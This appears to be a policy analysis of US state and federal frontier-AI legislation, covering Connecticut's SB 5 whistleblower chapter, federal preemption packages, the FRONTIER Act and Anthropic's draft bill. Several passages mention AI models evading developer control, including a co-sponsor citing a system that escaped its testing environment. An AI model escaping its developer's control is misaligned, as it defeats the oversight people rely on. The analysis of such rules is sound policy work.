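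Narrow scope wasn't enough to get a frontier bill signed. Governors rejected SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act, which were about as narrow as the bills that replaced them. But narrowness probably helped in Illinois. Six of the eight bills in the Senate package passed committee unanimously, while the bills on data privacy and rent-setting software split the committee by party. If leaders had merged all eight, Republicans who liked the frontier rules would have had to accept those two bills as well.

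This doesn't show that including child safety would have lost votes. The Senate's chatbot bill also passed committee unanimously, and SB 3261 had a Republican co-sponsor, Sen. Sue Rezin.

The narrow laws will also apply to more models and companies over time. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will exempt some of their developers from the heavier duties. But Kudon expects more companies to pass the revenue threshold as AI spreads, and supporters of a later repeal could recruit them.

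**Weakness** fits the table if it means having no release ban. All three versions without a ban became law, and none of the three with one did. Legislators in California and New York were willing to pass a ban, but the governors objected. Other strong duties sometimes survived, such as Illinois's audits, which TechNet opposed. A weak bill here therefore means one that doesn't let the state decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Iwry, who called SB 315 a low baseline, said it reflected what lawmakers thought was "politically achievable."

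**Endorsement** fits the three cases almost as well, but it's partly a result of weak bills, since companies find it easier to support a bill that leaves release decisions to them. New York's legislature passed the stronger RAISE Act without an endorsement from either company, which suggests that legislators didn't need one. Endorsements may matter more to governors, who worry about driving away a large employer and can change a bill at the last minute. They may also help more with keeping a specific duty in a bill than with passing it. California and New York both dropped audits when industry opposed them, and Illinois kept them when the two best-known developers didn't object.

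Anthropic supported the House bill that joined frontier rules to child-safety plans, but the legislature chose SB 315 instead.

Democratic control was clearly not enough either, since Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states when each of the failed bills came up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a similar proposal in Massachusetts, which Democrats also control, but Massachusetts isn't among the states that have enacted such a law. In Illinois, SB 315 also had Republican support. Every Republican who voted in the House supported it, and the only votes against it came from five Republican senators.

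Democratic control may have mattered mainly because it reduced the White House's influence. Utah's HB 286 died in a Republican legislature after the White House opposed it. When Illinois senators faced possible federal retaliation, including the loss of broadband money, Cunningham said they would "do the right thing regardless of those threats." Testing whether party control decides the outcome would require a frontier-only bill in a Republican state, with the companies' support.

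## What was left of the frontier rules in Connecticut's broad AI law?

Only whistleblower protections were left in Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026. The law bars frontier developers from having policies that punish employees who warn of a catastrophe, and it requires the largest developers to set up an internal channel for such warnings. It doesn't require a published safety framework, a report on each new model or incident reports to the state, and neither did the first full draft. Legislators later cut a duty to investigate employees' warnings and act on them.

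Connecticut is the only state covered so far that has enacted frontier provisions as part of a package, so SB 5 is the best available evidence of what happens to them when they are bundled with other AI rules.

### One law, 39 sections

The enacted text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), runs to 74 pages, and the frontier chapter takes up about five of them. These are the main chapters:

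| Chapter | Main rules | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI subscriptions | Sellers disclose usage limits before charging | October 2026 |
| Frontier developers | Whistleblower protection and an internal reporting channel | October 2026; channel by January 2027 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Officials plan a program for testing AI products under looser rules | Recommendations due January 2028 |
| Companion chatbots | Operators refer users at risk of suicide to help, remind users that they are talking to AI, and prevent romantic or manipulative behavior toward minors | January 2027 |
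| Hiring and employment tools | Employers tell applicants and workers when software influences a decision about them | October 2027 |
| Content provenance | Providers with over 1 million monthly users embed data showing that AI made or altered an image, recording or video | October 2026 |
| Layoff notices | Employers announcing mass layoffs tell the state whether AI was a reason | October 2026 |
| Social media for minors | Platforms get a parent's consent before showing minors personalized feeds, and limit those feeds to an hour a day by default | January 2028 |

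Most of the other sections set up training programs or deal with the state's own use of AI, but WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut’s New Omnibus AI Law* (2026) describes two that could matter for frontier models. One creates a working group whose tasks include proposing legislation on general-purpose AI models. The other sets up a pilot program, ending in June 2030, in which up to five private organizations will check AI models against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. A company whose model passes could use the result as evidence if it is sued for such harm.

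### How the whistleblower chapter works

The chapter uses the same numerical thresholds as California's SB 53 to define a frontier developer, a large frontier developer and a catastrophe. But its definition of catastrophic risk omits one of the three model behaviors listed in SB 53, evading the developer's control, so a model that does this doesn't count unless it also does one of the other two. The definition also relies on the term "frontier model", which the chapter never defines. A court would probably take it to mean a model above the computing threshold.

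The whistleblower protections are written as a ban on company rules. A frontier developer cannot have a policy or contract that allows it to punish any employee for using the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to public bodies. It also cannot have one that lets managers retaliate against a "covered employee" who reasonably believes she has reported a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. As written, a manager who punished someone without such a policy might not violate this chapter, though he might violate other laws.

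Suppose an engineer at a large developer tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and her managers ignore alarming results. From January 2027 she can report this anonymously inside the company. The company must give her "reasonable updates" and share her report at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any she accuses. The chapter mentions an investigation but doesn't require one, and the company doesn't have to fix the problem or tell the state. The chapter wouldn't cover a colleague in marketing who learned the same thing.

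The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in about every minute. The attorney general can also seek a court order, which is a more serious threat because the order stays in force during an appeal and the developer pays the state's legal costs if it loses.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* sums up the chapter as borrowing "the language of frontier AI laws, but not the full architecture."

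### What legislators cut, and when

The Connecticut General Assembly's first full draft, from February 25, already limited the frontier chapter to whistleblowing, so it had no safety framework for later bargaining to remove. But its whistleblower rules were stronger than the enacted ones, and the committee version of April 2 still included them.

| Subject | Committee version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
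| Response to a warning | Investigate, and "immediately take action to eliminate such danger" if the warning proves right | No explicit duty to investigate or act |
| Updates to the employee | Monthly, until the company reaches a conclusion | "Reasonable" |
| Model evades control | Counts as a route to catastrophe | Doesn't count by itself |
| Cyberattack | Includes malicious activity to collect information | Must involve unauthorized access and also impair data or a system |
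| Notice of rights | All employees | Covered employees only |
| Regulations | State consumer protection commissioner may write them | No such power |
| Maximum fine | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One change broadened the rules. The committee version required notices only in a developer's Connecticut workplaces, while the enacted requirement covers "any workplace" the developer maintains.

The cuts came in April. The bill's author, Sen. James Maroney, prepared several strike-all amendments, which replace a bill's entire text. One had already dropped the duty to act before the Senate adopted a later amendment on April 21.

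It isn't clear who asked for this cut. Large frontier developers gained the most from it, since they would otherwise have had a legal duty to respond to their own employees' warnings. At the March 4 hearing, the trade group CCIA (2026) objected that the bill didn't explain what counted as a "specific and substantial" danger, or how quickly a company had to act on one. But the committee kept the duty when it approved the bill 12 days later, and the judiciary and appropriations committees then approved the bill without changing the text. The law also still uses the phrase "specific and substantial danger". The objection may have contributed to the cut, but no source connects the two.

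The frontier chapter did not lose more than the others. Legislators removed provisions in the committee version that would have let parents sue over chatbots that harmed minors and given rejected job applicants an explanation of how software had contributed to the decision. They also removed limits on using AI to override state employees' union contracts, even though unions had testified for the bill partly because of those protections. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), from the state's main business association, says that the group worked throughout the process to narrow the bill. Including popular subjects in the package didn't protect the frontier chapter from cuts.

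### From a veto threat to a signature

Maroney had tried to pass a broad AI bill the year before. His SB 2 passed the Senate 32 to 4 in May 2025, after supporters removed its most controversial sections (Craven 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). Lamont still thought the bill could drive startups out of the state and threatened to veto it. The House never took it up, although the Hartford Business Journal reported that 18 small business owners had written to the speaker to demand a vote.

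In 2026 Maroney started with a narrower approach but ended up with another broad bill. In April he folded several measures into SB 5, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that relays reporting by CT Mirror. They included hiring rules from the labor committee and two bills that Lamont backed, SB 86 on the regulatory sandbox and HB 5037 on minors' use of social media and chatbots. Maroney said that the session was running out of time and legislators were "trying to combine where we can".

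The Senate passed the package 32 to 4, the same margin as SB 2. The House approved it 131 to 17 on May 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). The identical Senate votes suggest that bundling won SB 5 few extra senators. SB 2 already had the votes there in 2025 but lacked the governor's consent.

Republican critics objected to the size of the bill and the speed of the process. Sen. Rob Sampson complained that he had just received the text, and that it was the third or fourth replacement in about 24 hours. Sen. Henri Martin wanted a simpler bill that did less. The minority leader, Stephen Harding, preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. PPC Land's account doesn't mention any senator raising the frontier chapter.

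Industry groups then asked Lamont to veto the bill. NetChoice (2026) did so on May 6, mostly because of the social media and chatbot chapters, and wanted him to pursue the AI training and workforce programs as separate legislation. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA asked for a veto the next day, warning of a fragmented regulatory environment. Lamont couldn't split the bill once it reached his desk, so rejecting the regulations would have meant vetoing the programs too, along with the rules for minors that he had proposed himself.

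The Connecticut General Assembly's official bill history lists May 27 as the date Governor Lamont signed the bill. Law firms give different dates, including May 29 in an alert by Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), and Lamont held a signing ceremony on June 2.

Lamont's stated reasons had little to do with catastrophic risk. At the time of the Senate vote, his spokesperson said the bill "provides helpful clarity and promotes user safety in specific use cases." Connecticut Senate Democrats' *AI Bill Signing Ceremony* (2026) says Lamont developed the act with Maroney and the state attorney general in response to federal inaction. He signed it despite President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Compared with SB 2, the new bill had narrower rules for particular uses of AI and also included his own proposals, and either change could have won him over.

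### Did the package help?

The whistleblower protection in SB 5 might not have passed on its own. Connecticut had a short session and many AI bills, so a small whistleblower bill would have had to compete for floor time. As part of the package, it needed almost none. Casas Salleras and colleagues suspect that small hitchhiker bills succeed this way, with few people noticing them.

But that argument depends on the whistleblower bill being hard to pass, and there is little sign that it was. Lamont would have had little reason to veto it, since it had a $1,000 fine and no duty to publish anything. Illinois passed a far more demanding frontier bill that same month as a standalone measure. A separate Connecticut bill would probably have had enough support, though it might have failed for lack of attention.

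The other possibility is that the frontier chapter got in because it had been reduced to something that drew little opposition. CCIA and NetChoice both criticized it, and NetChoice argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that it could cover almost any capable AI system. But NetChoice gave this one paragraph of a long letter and spent far more space on the warning labels for social media. The chapter's modest scope can't be the whole explanation, since the stronger version had already passed three committees. It seems to have mattered most at the end, when Maroney needed a text that the governor would sign.

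The evidence fits this second explanation better. If the package had given the frontier chapter real bargaining power, the chapter should have kept at least one duty that companies resisted, but the main candidate, the duty to act on warnings, was dropped. Maroney's leverage was also limited. Lamont wanted the social media rules, but the General Law Committee had approved them in March as a separate bill, HB 5037, which was already on the House calendar. He could reasonably expect to get those rules without accepting a tougher frontier chapter.

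The practical benefit may also be small. California already protects many of the employees the chapter covers. Safety staff in New York would gain more if Connecticut's law covers them, because New York's frontier law has no whistleblower provisions. The notice requirement's wording suggests that it might, but a court could decide that Connecticut cannot regulate how a company treats employees in New York.

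SB 5 makes it a little easier to add stronger duties later. Connecticut now has most of the definitions a frontier law needs, so legislators could amend the same section to require safety frameworks or incident reports. The working group gives them an occasion to propose this, but they would have to find the votes without a package built around the governor's social media bill.

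## What have federal packages done with frontier rules?

In Congress, frontier rules have mostly been offered to win votes for blocking state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans tried to block those laws without offering any frontier rules, and the Senate rejected the attempt 99 to 1. The main drafts of 2026 would displace fewer state laws and put heavier duties on developers, but Congress hadn't passed any of them by early December. Unions and safety groups opposed the broadest package even though it had provisions on labor and safety, and its drafters then moved the frontier rules into a separate bill.

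### Two riders with nothing in return

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was the work of Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and was part of the 2025 budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, says the provision would have taken funding away from states that enforced AI regulations. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium.

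The budget bill could pass without the moratorium, as in the earlier example of a popular bill with an unpopular addition. The moratorium's supporters also had nothing to trade for the votes they lacked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI writes that the moratorium would have replaced the affected state laws with "essentially nothing" (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

House Republicans then considered adding preemption to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. President Trump supported the idea, but three other Republicans, Sen. Josh Hawley, Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene and Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, publicly opposed it, according to a news report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that the attempt failed, although this rider and the earlier one both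 had the president's support and were meant for bills that were going to pass.

### What the president could do alone

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

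An executive order can't repeal a state law. Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, made this argument against the order and again in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on preemption. The statement would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lawsuits can still put pressure on states. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI act on the day the Justice Department joined a suit against the law. But lawsuits challenge one state's law at a time, so companies that want a uniform national rule still need Congress.

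The White House set out what it wanted from Congress in a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon." States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

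On catastrophic risk, the framework calls only for national security agencies to be able to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers in consultation with developers. It proposes no duties for developers and opposes creating a federal body to write AI rules. It goes much further on child safety, proposing tools for parents to control children's accounts and limits on features that encourage self-harm. A legislator could therefore support the framework as a child-safety measure without voting for any frontier rules.

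### Blackburn's package

Blackburn had led the vote against the moratorium, but she was willing to preempt some state laws as part of a larger bargain. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act was a 291-page discussion draft by March 2026. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, describes the draft as an attempt to overcome resistance to preemption, including among Republicans, by combining it with protections for children, creators and conservative speech.

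The draft included several bills that already had their own supporters. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to protect minors, and the NO FAKES Act would let people control digital copies of their voice and likeness. Other titles would let people sue AI developers for harm and would declare that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

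*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, a summary by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office of an earlier version of the bill, describes the frontier rules. They would have required large developers to write protocols for catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. A separate section would have banned the release of an advanced system until its developer had complied with a federal evaluation program. None of the three state frontier laws has such a requirement.

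In exchange, the frontier section would have preempted state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The preemption covered the same subject as the federal duties, so other state AI laws would have survived it. Latham & Watkins reports that the March draft's child-safety title let states protect minors more strictly than federal law. The summary's frontier section mentions no such allowance, so states might have been able to set stricter rules for children's accounts but not for biological weapons.

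The other titles added opponents who had no interest in frontier models. Repealing Section 230 would affect every website that hosts user posts, and the copyright title contradicted the White House's preference for leaving copyright questions to the courts. Blackburn had worked with the White House on the draft, but Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* reported that it wasn't clear where Cruz stood. He chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Blackburn had defeated his moratorium.

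### The Great American AI Act

The next package came from a Republican who had supported the moratorium, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat who had wanted stronger oversight of AI, Lori Trahan. They released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its 45 sections fell into four titles:

- Frontier governance, which also covered AI fraud and a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech.
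- Workforce, with grants for AI education, better data on jobs, and layoff notices that would disclose AI's role.
- Cybersecurity, including renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about threats.
- Research and international cooperation, including public computing resources and technical standards.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists 12 existing bipartisan bills folded into the draft. The cybersecurity renewal came closest to being the package's core, since the law was due to expire at the end of September. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections had already held up a long renewal, so it may have been a weak core.

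The frontier title took its safety frameworks and incident reports from the state laws. Its main addition was a licensing system for auditors, run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Illinois's audits cover only whether the company followed its framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists a maximum fine of $1 million a day and an authorization of $100 million a year for the center.

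Bullock argues that the power to write regulations mattered most. Under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors have a reason to compete by being easy to satisfy. The Commerce Department could prevent this by setting standards for independence and revoking licenses. He also faulted the draft for not clearly requiring a company to act when an auditor found its safeguards inadequate. The draft protected whistleblowers only when they reported a violation of federal law, so an engineer who warned of a legal but dangerous project would get no protection.

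In return for federal duties on transparency and audits, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Both the duties and the preemption would expire after three years, which limits how much either side could lose. A preempted state law usually stays on the books, so California could start enforcing SB 53 again if Congress let both lapse. Because they expire together, developers who wanted to renew the preemption would face legislators who wanted to renew the audits.

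### Why the package won so few friends

The draft's opponents objected mainly to the preemption. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation) and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics. The software and technology trade associations BSA and ITI supported the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some industry groups opposed it.

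The AFL-CIO's opposition is especially relevant to vote trading because the draft had a title on workers, including the notice of AI layoffs that unions have asked states to require. But most of that title funded data, forecasts, training and studies, and it gave unions little that would have justified losing state laws.

Including the 12 bills in the draft didn't guarantee their sponsors' support either. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had sponsored two of them, but he also co-chaired a House Democratic commission on AI whose leaders said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." A member can want his own bill to pass and still think the package requires him to accept too much in return, particularly if he has other ways to pass the bill.

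Groups focused on catastrophic risk were among the critics, even though the frontier title addressed that risk. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts."

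Much of the dispute was about how many state laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office named the three state frontier laws, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarking. It said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws. DLA Piper thought state rules on companion chatbots would survive, because the draft exempted rules on how companies deploy and use AI.

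Bullock was less sure. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging suicide. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, the law regulates deployment. If it can comply only by retraining the model, a court might decide that the law regulates development. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about California's ban on selling certain pig meat on animal-welfare grounds. Federal law prevented states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the court treated the sales ban as a regulation of slaughterhouses.

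This uncertainty gave other groups a reason to fight the draft. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that the tech industry would "weaponize" the freeze in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. One signer was Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed in February.

Bullock called the draft's frontier rules the best yet proposed at the federal level, but he judged the draft harmful as written, largely because it would also block laws that states had not yet passed. He thought a narrower exchange, which he calls one-to-one preemption, could have won over most safety groups and made child-safety advocates neutral. Under this exchange, stronger federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk would replace state rules on those subjects only.

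In the earlier invented example, the country gained 0.10 when a federal statute displaced existing state rules. If states would have added rules worth another 0.20 during the freeze, the country instead loses 0.10. The federal rules could still be worth it if states would have added little, or if a federal regulator could do things no state could.

### The FRONTIER Act

After the authors split up the draft, the science committee approved its share of the bills in July. The frontier rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and Saxena reports that Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in September. The uncontroversial parts had advanced separately, so their popularity could no longer help the frontier rules.

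The new text is U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also a licensed assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

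The spending test would cover a startup that spends heavily before it earns much, which the California and New York laws do not. But the assessment of adequacy now applies to fewer companies than in the June draft, and audits are yearly instead of every six months.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days if he makes a preliminary determination that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft's official summary doesn't mention this power. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, with a new finding each time. A developer that disobeys could pay $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds.

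This stronger power may have come from the split, since the bill's authors no longer had to keep supporters of the research and workforce titles happy, from news of an AI incident, or both. Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment (in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). We can't separate the two effects using the bill's timing.

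Section 9(b), the preemption clause, is much closer to Bullock's one-to-one exchange, because it covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive unless a disclosure concerned catastrophic risk. State whistleblower laws, including the frontier chapter of Connecticut's SB 5, would probably survive too, because the clause doesn't cover retaliation.

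As worded, section 9(b) would displace the duties that California, New York and Illinois enacted, but not a ban on releasing dangerous models of the kind that governors in California and New York had rejected. Developers would surely argue that a state ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and a court might agree.

Other parts of the clause are broader than they look:

- **No expiry date.** Section 9 has no counterpart to the June draft's three-year limit, so states would lose these powers until Congress restored them.
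- **Gaps in coverage.** A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework in California. It would be too small for that duty under the FRONTIER Act, but section 9(b) could still stop California from requiring it.
- **Incident reports.** The clause covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", which could include much less than a catastrophe. A state might be unable to make a developer report that its chatbot had encouraged an adult to commit suicide.
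- **Thresholds that only rise.** Commerce officials could increase the 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law.

The bill exempts state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms of AI, including rules on self-harm content, age verification and parental controls. This exemption covers more than the general child-safety laws that the White House framework protected, so it would settle in the states' favor the dispute that NetChoice raised over chatbot laws.

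The exemption would protect only part of a bill like Utah's HB 286. Utah could still require a child-protection plan from a chatbot company, but not a public plan for preventing catastrophes. The exemption also weakens the case for a joint defense against preemption, because child-safety groups have much less reason to help supporters of frontier rules once their own laws are exempt.

### A judge, a secretary or a kill switch

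In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was pitching its own draft bill to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story, describes an emergency power with stricter requirements than the FRONTIER Act's. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The risk would have to be imminent, meet the usual thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

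The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model first and leave the company to challenge the decision afterward, while Anthropic's draft would let the model keep running until the government persuaded a judge. The draft would better protect companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it could delay action by days when a dangerous model is already running. Bullock called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

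Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas as section 9(b). Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether its draft counts as a strong federal law.

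Both proposals would also protect developers from other parts of the federal government by making the new procedure the only way for federal officials to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophe. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company didn't restore access until July 1. After that, a company might accept a demanding federal law simply because it sets out who can shut a model down, on what evidence and for how long.

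Other members of Congress wrote standalone frontier bills. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a bill by Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder restriction after certain incidents, including one where unintended AI conduct caused ten deaths. That casualty threshold is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the department could act only after an incident had occurred.

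In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Cruz worked on their own catastrophic-risk bill. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it in September among the bills that members had not yet introduced. A year earlier, Cruz had tried to block state AI laws without any federal replacement.

### What industry would be buying

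How much frontier supporters can demand in exchange for preemption depends on what it is worth to the companies that want it. The best-known estimate comes from CCIA, whose chief economist calculated that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Federal taxes usually take about 17 percent of the economy's output, so that revenue implies over $3 trillion in additional output. Even if the estimate were right, it would cover the benefit of preempting all kinds of state AI laws, and frontier laws affect only a few companies.

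Frontier developers would save much less if the existing frontier laws were preempted. California, New York and Illinois have similar requirements, and the biggest developers supported or accepted all three laws. Preemption would protect them from future state laws, such as a release ban in a fourth state or audits that follow a different standard. Ordinary software companies care more about rules on hiring tools, pricing and automated decisions, and they would gain almost nothing from section 9(b). CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act.

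The proposals therefore offer different things to different parts of the industry:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Frontier duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development and other "undue burdens" | None |
| Blackburn's package, December 2025 summary | Rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks | Protocols, reports, evaluation before release |
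| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Rules on developing any AI model, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some rules in the same three areas | Testing, outside evaluation, court-ordered suspension |
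| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | FRONTIER Act duties, plus rules on AI that helps build AI |

A broad package can offer preemption that many companies want, but it draws many opponents because it threatens many state laws. A frontier-only bill threatens few state laws, but only a handful of developers would lobby for it. Those developers are rich, and several have already said they can accept federal rules, so the narrower deal looks easier to complete. It also gives supporters of frontier rules less to bargain with, because they can no longer offer companies relief from rules on hiring software.

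Trahan's revision, which she outlined on November 19, switches to floor preemption and so nearly abandons the exchange. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. A developer that already follows the strictest state law would gain little from a floor, since that law would still apply.

Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act counts any theft of weights. If its reporting deadline turned out to be longer than 72 hours, Illinois's law would be stricter on timing and weaker on coverage, and a federal floor would need a rule for comparing the two laws.

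### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

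Congress is trying to restrict AI chip exports before new members arrive in January. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders and the Senate banking chairman have agreed to attach three bills to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The bills would limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and make chips easier to track. The defense act still has to pass.

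These riders regulate chip sales rather than how developers manage frontier models, but they show what it takes to get an AI measure into the defense bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar chip measure removed from the bill. This time the riders had support from both parties, Nvidia's chief executive was embroiled in a scandal, and every leader who could have kept them out agreed to include them. The frontier rules were much less far along, since they hadn't had a committee hearing by mid-September.

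The committee problem may continue into the new Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Without a select panel, a broad AI bill could again have to satisfy several committees.

The new Democratic majority can't enact a frontier statute by itself. It would need at least four Republican senators to end debate, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, which means at least 11 in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Democrats could offer stronger preemption to win that support, but Trahan's revision weakens preemption. They also have less reason to hurry, because they took full control of six more state governments in November and each state that passes its own frontier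 law makes a single national standard more valuable to developers.

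## Do laws on deepfakes, elections and child safety relieve the pressure for frontier rules?

Laws on deepfakes, elections and child safety probably don't relieve much of the pressure for frontier rules, although nobody has tested this directly. Experiments on climate policy show that offering people an easy measure can reduce their support for a costly one. The effect is strongest when both measures address the same problem and people expect to pay for the costly one themselves. These conditions only partly apply to frontier rules. Every state with frontier rules passed laws on other AI harms earlier or in the same bill. Those laws therefore don't rule out frontier rules, but they may have delayed or weakened them.

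If a popular child-safety law would take away the pressure to act on AI, supporters of frontier rules have a reason to bundle those rules into it. If it would make the next AI law easier to pass, they can let it pass first and save their effort for a standalone bill.

### Two effects of a first law

Under the relief hypothesis, a state that passes a law on chatbots and children becomes less likely to pass frontier rules, for three reasons. Legislators can tell voters they have acted on AI. The bill has used up hearings and staff time, which are scarce in a state like Utah with a 45-day session. And voters who were uneasy about AI in general may feel that someone has dealt with it.

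Under the momentum hypothesis, passing laws on other AI harms makes frontier rules more likely. The staff who drafted a chatbot law have learned how to define an AI developer and what companies will object to. The attorney general's office has people who can investigate a developer. The groups that campaigned for the law know whom to call in the legislature, and legislators who voted for one AI rule without political damage may be more willing to vote for another.

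Laws on deepfakes, elections and child safety could both relieve the pressure for frontier rules and build momentum for them, probably at different speeds. Legislators get most of the credit for a law right after it passes, while expertise and alliances take years to build. A study that followed states for only one session would tend to find relief, even if the laws eventually increased support for frontier rules.

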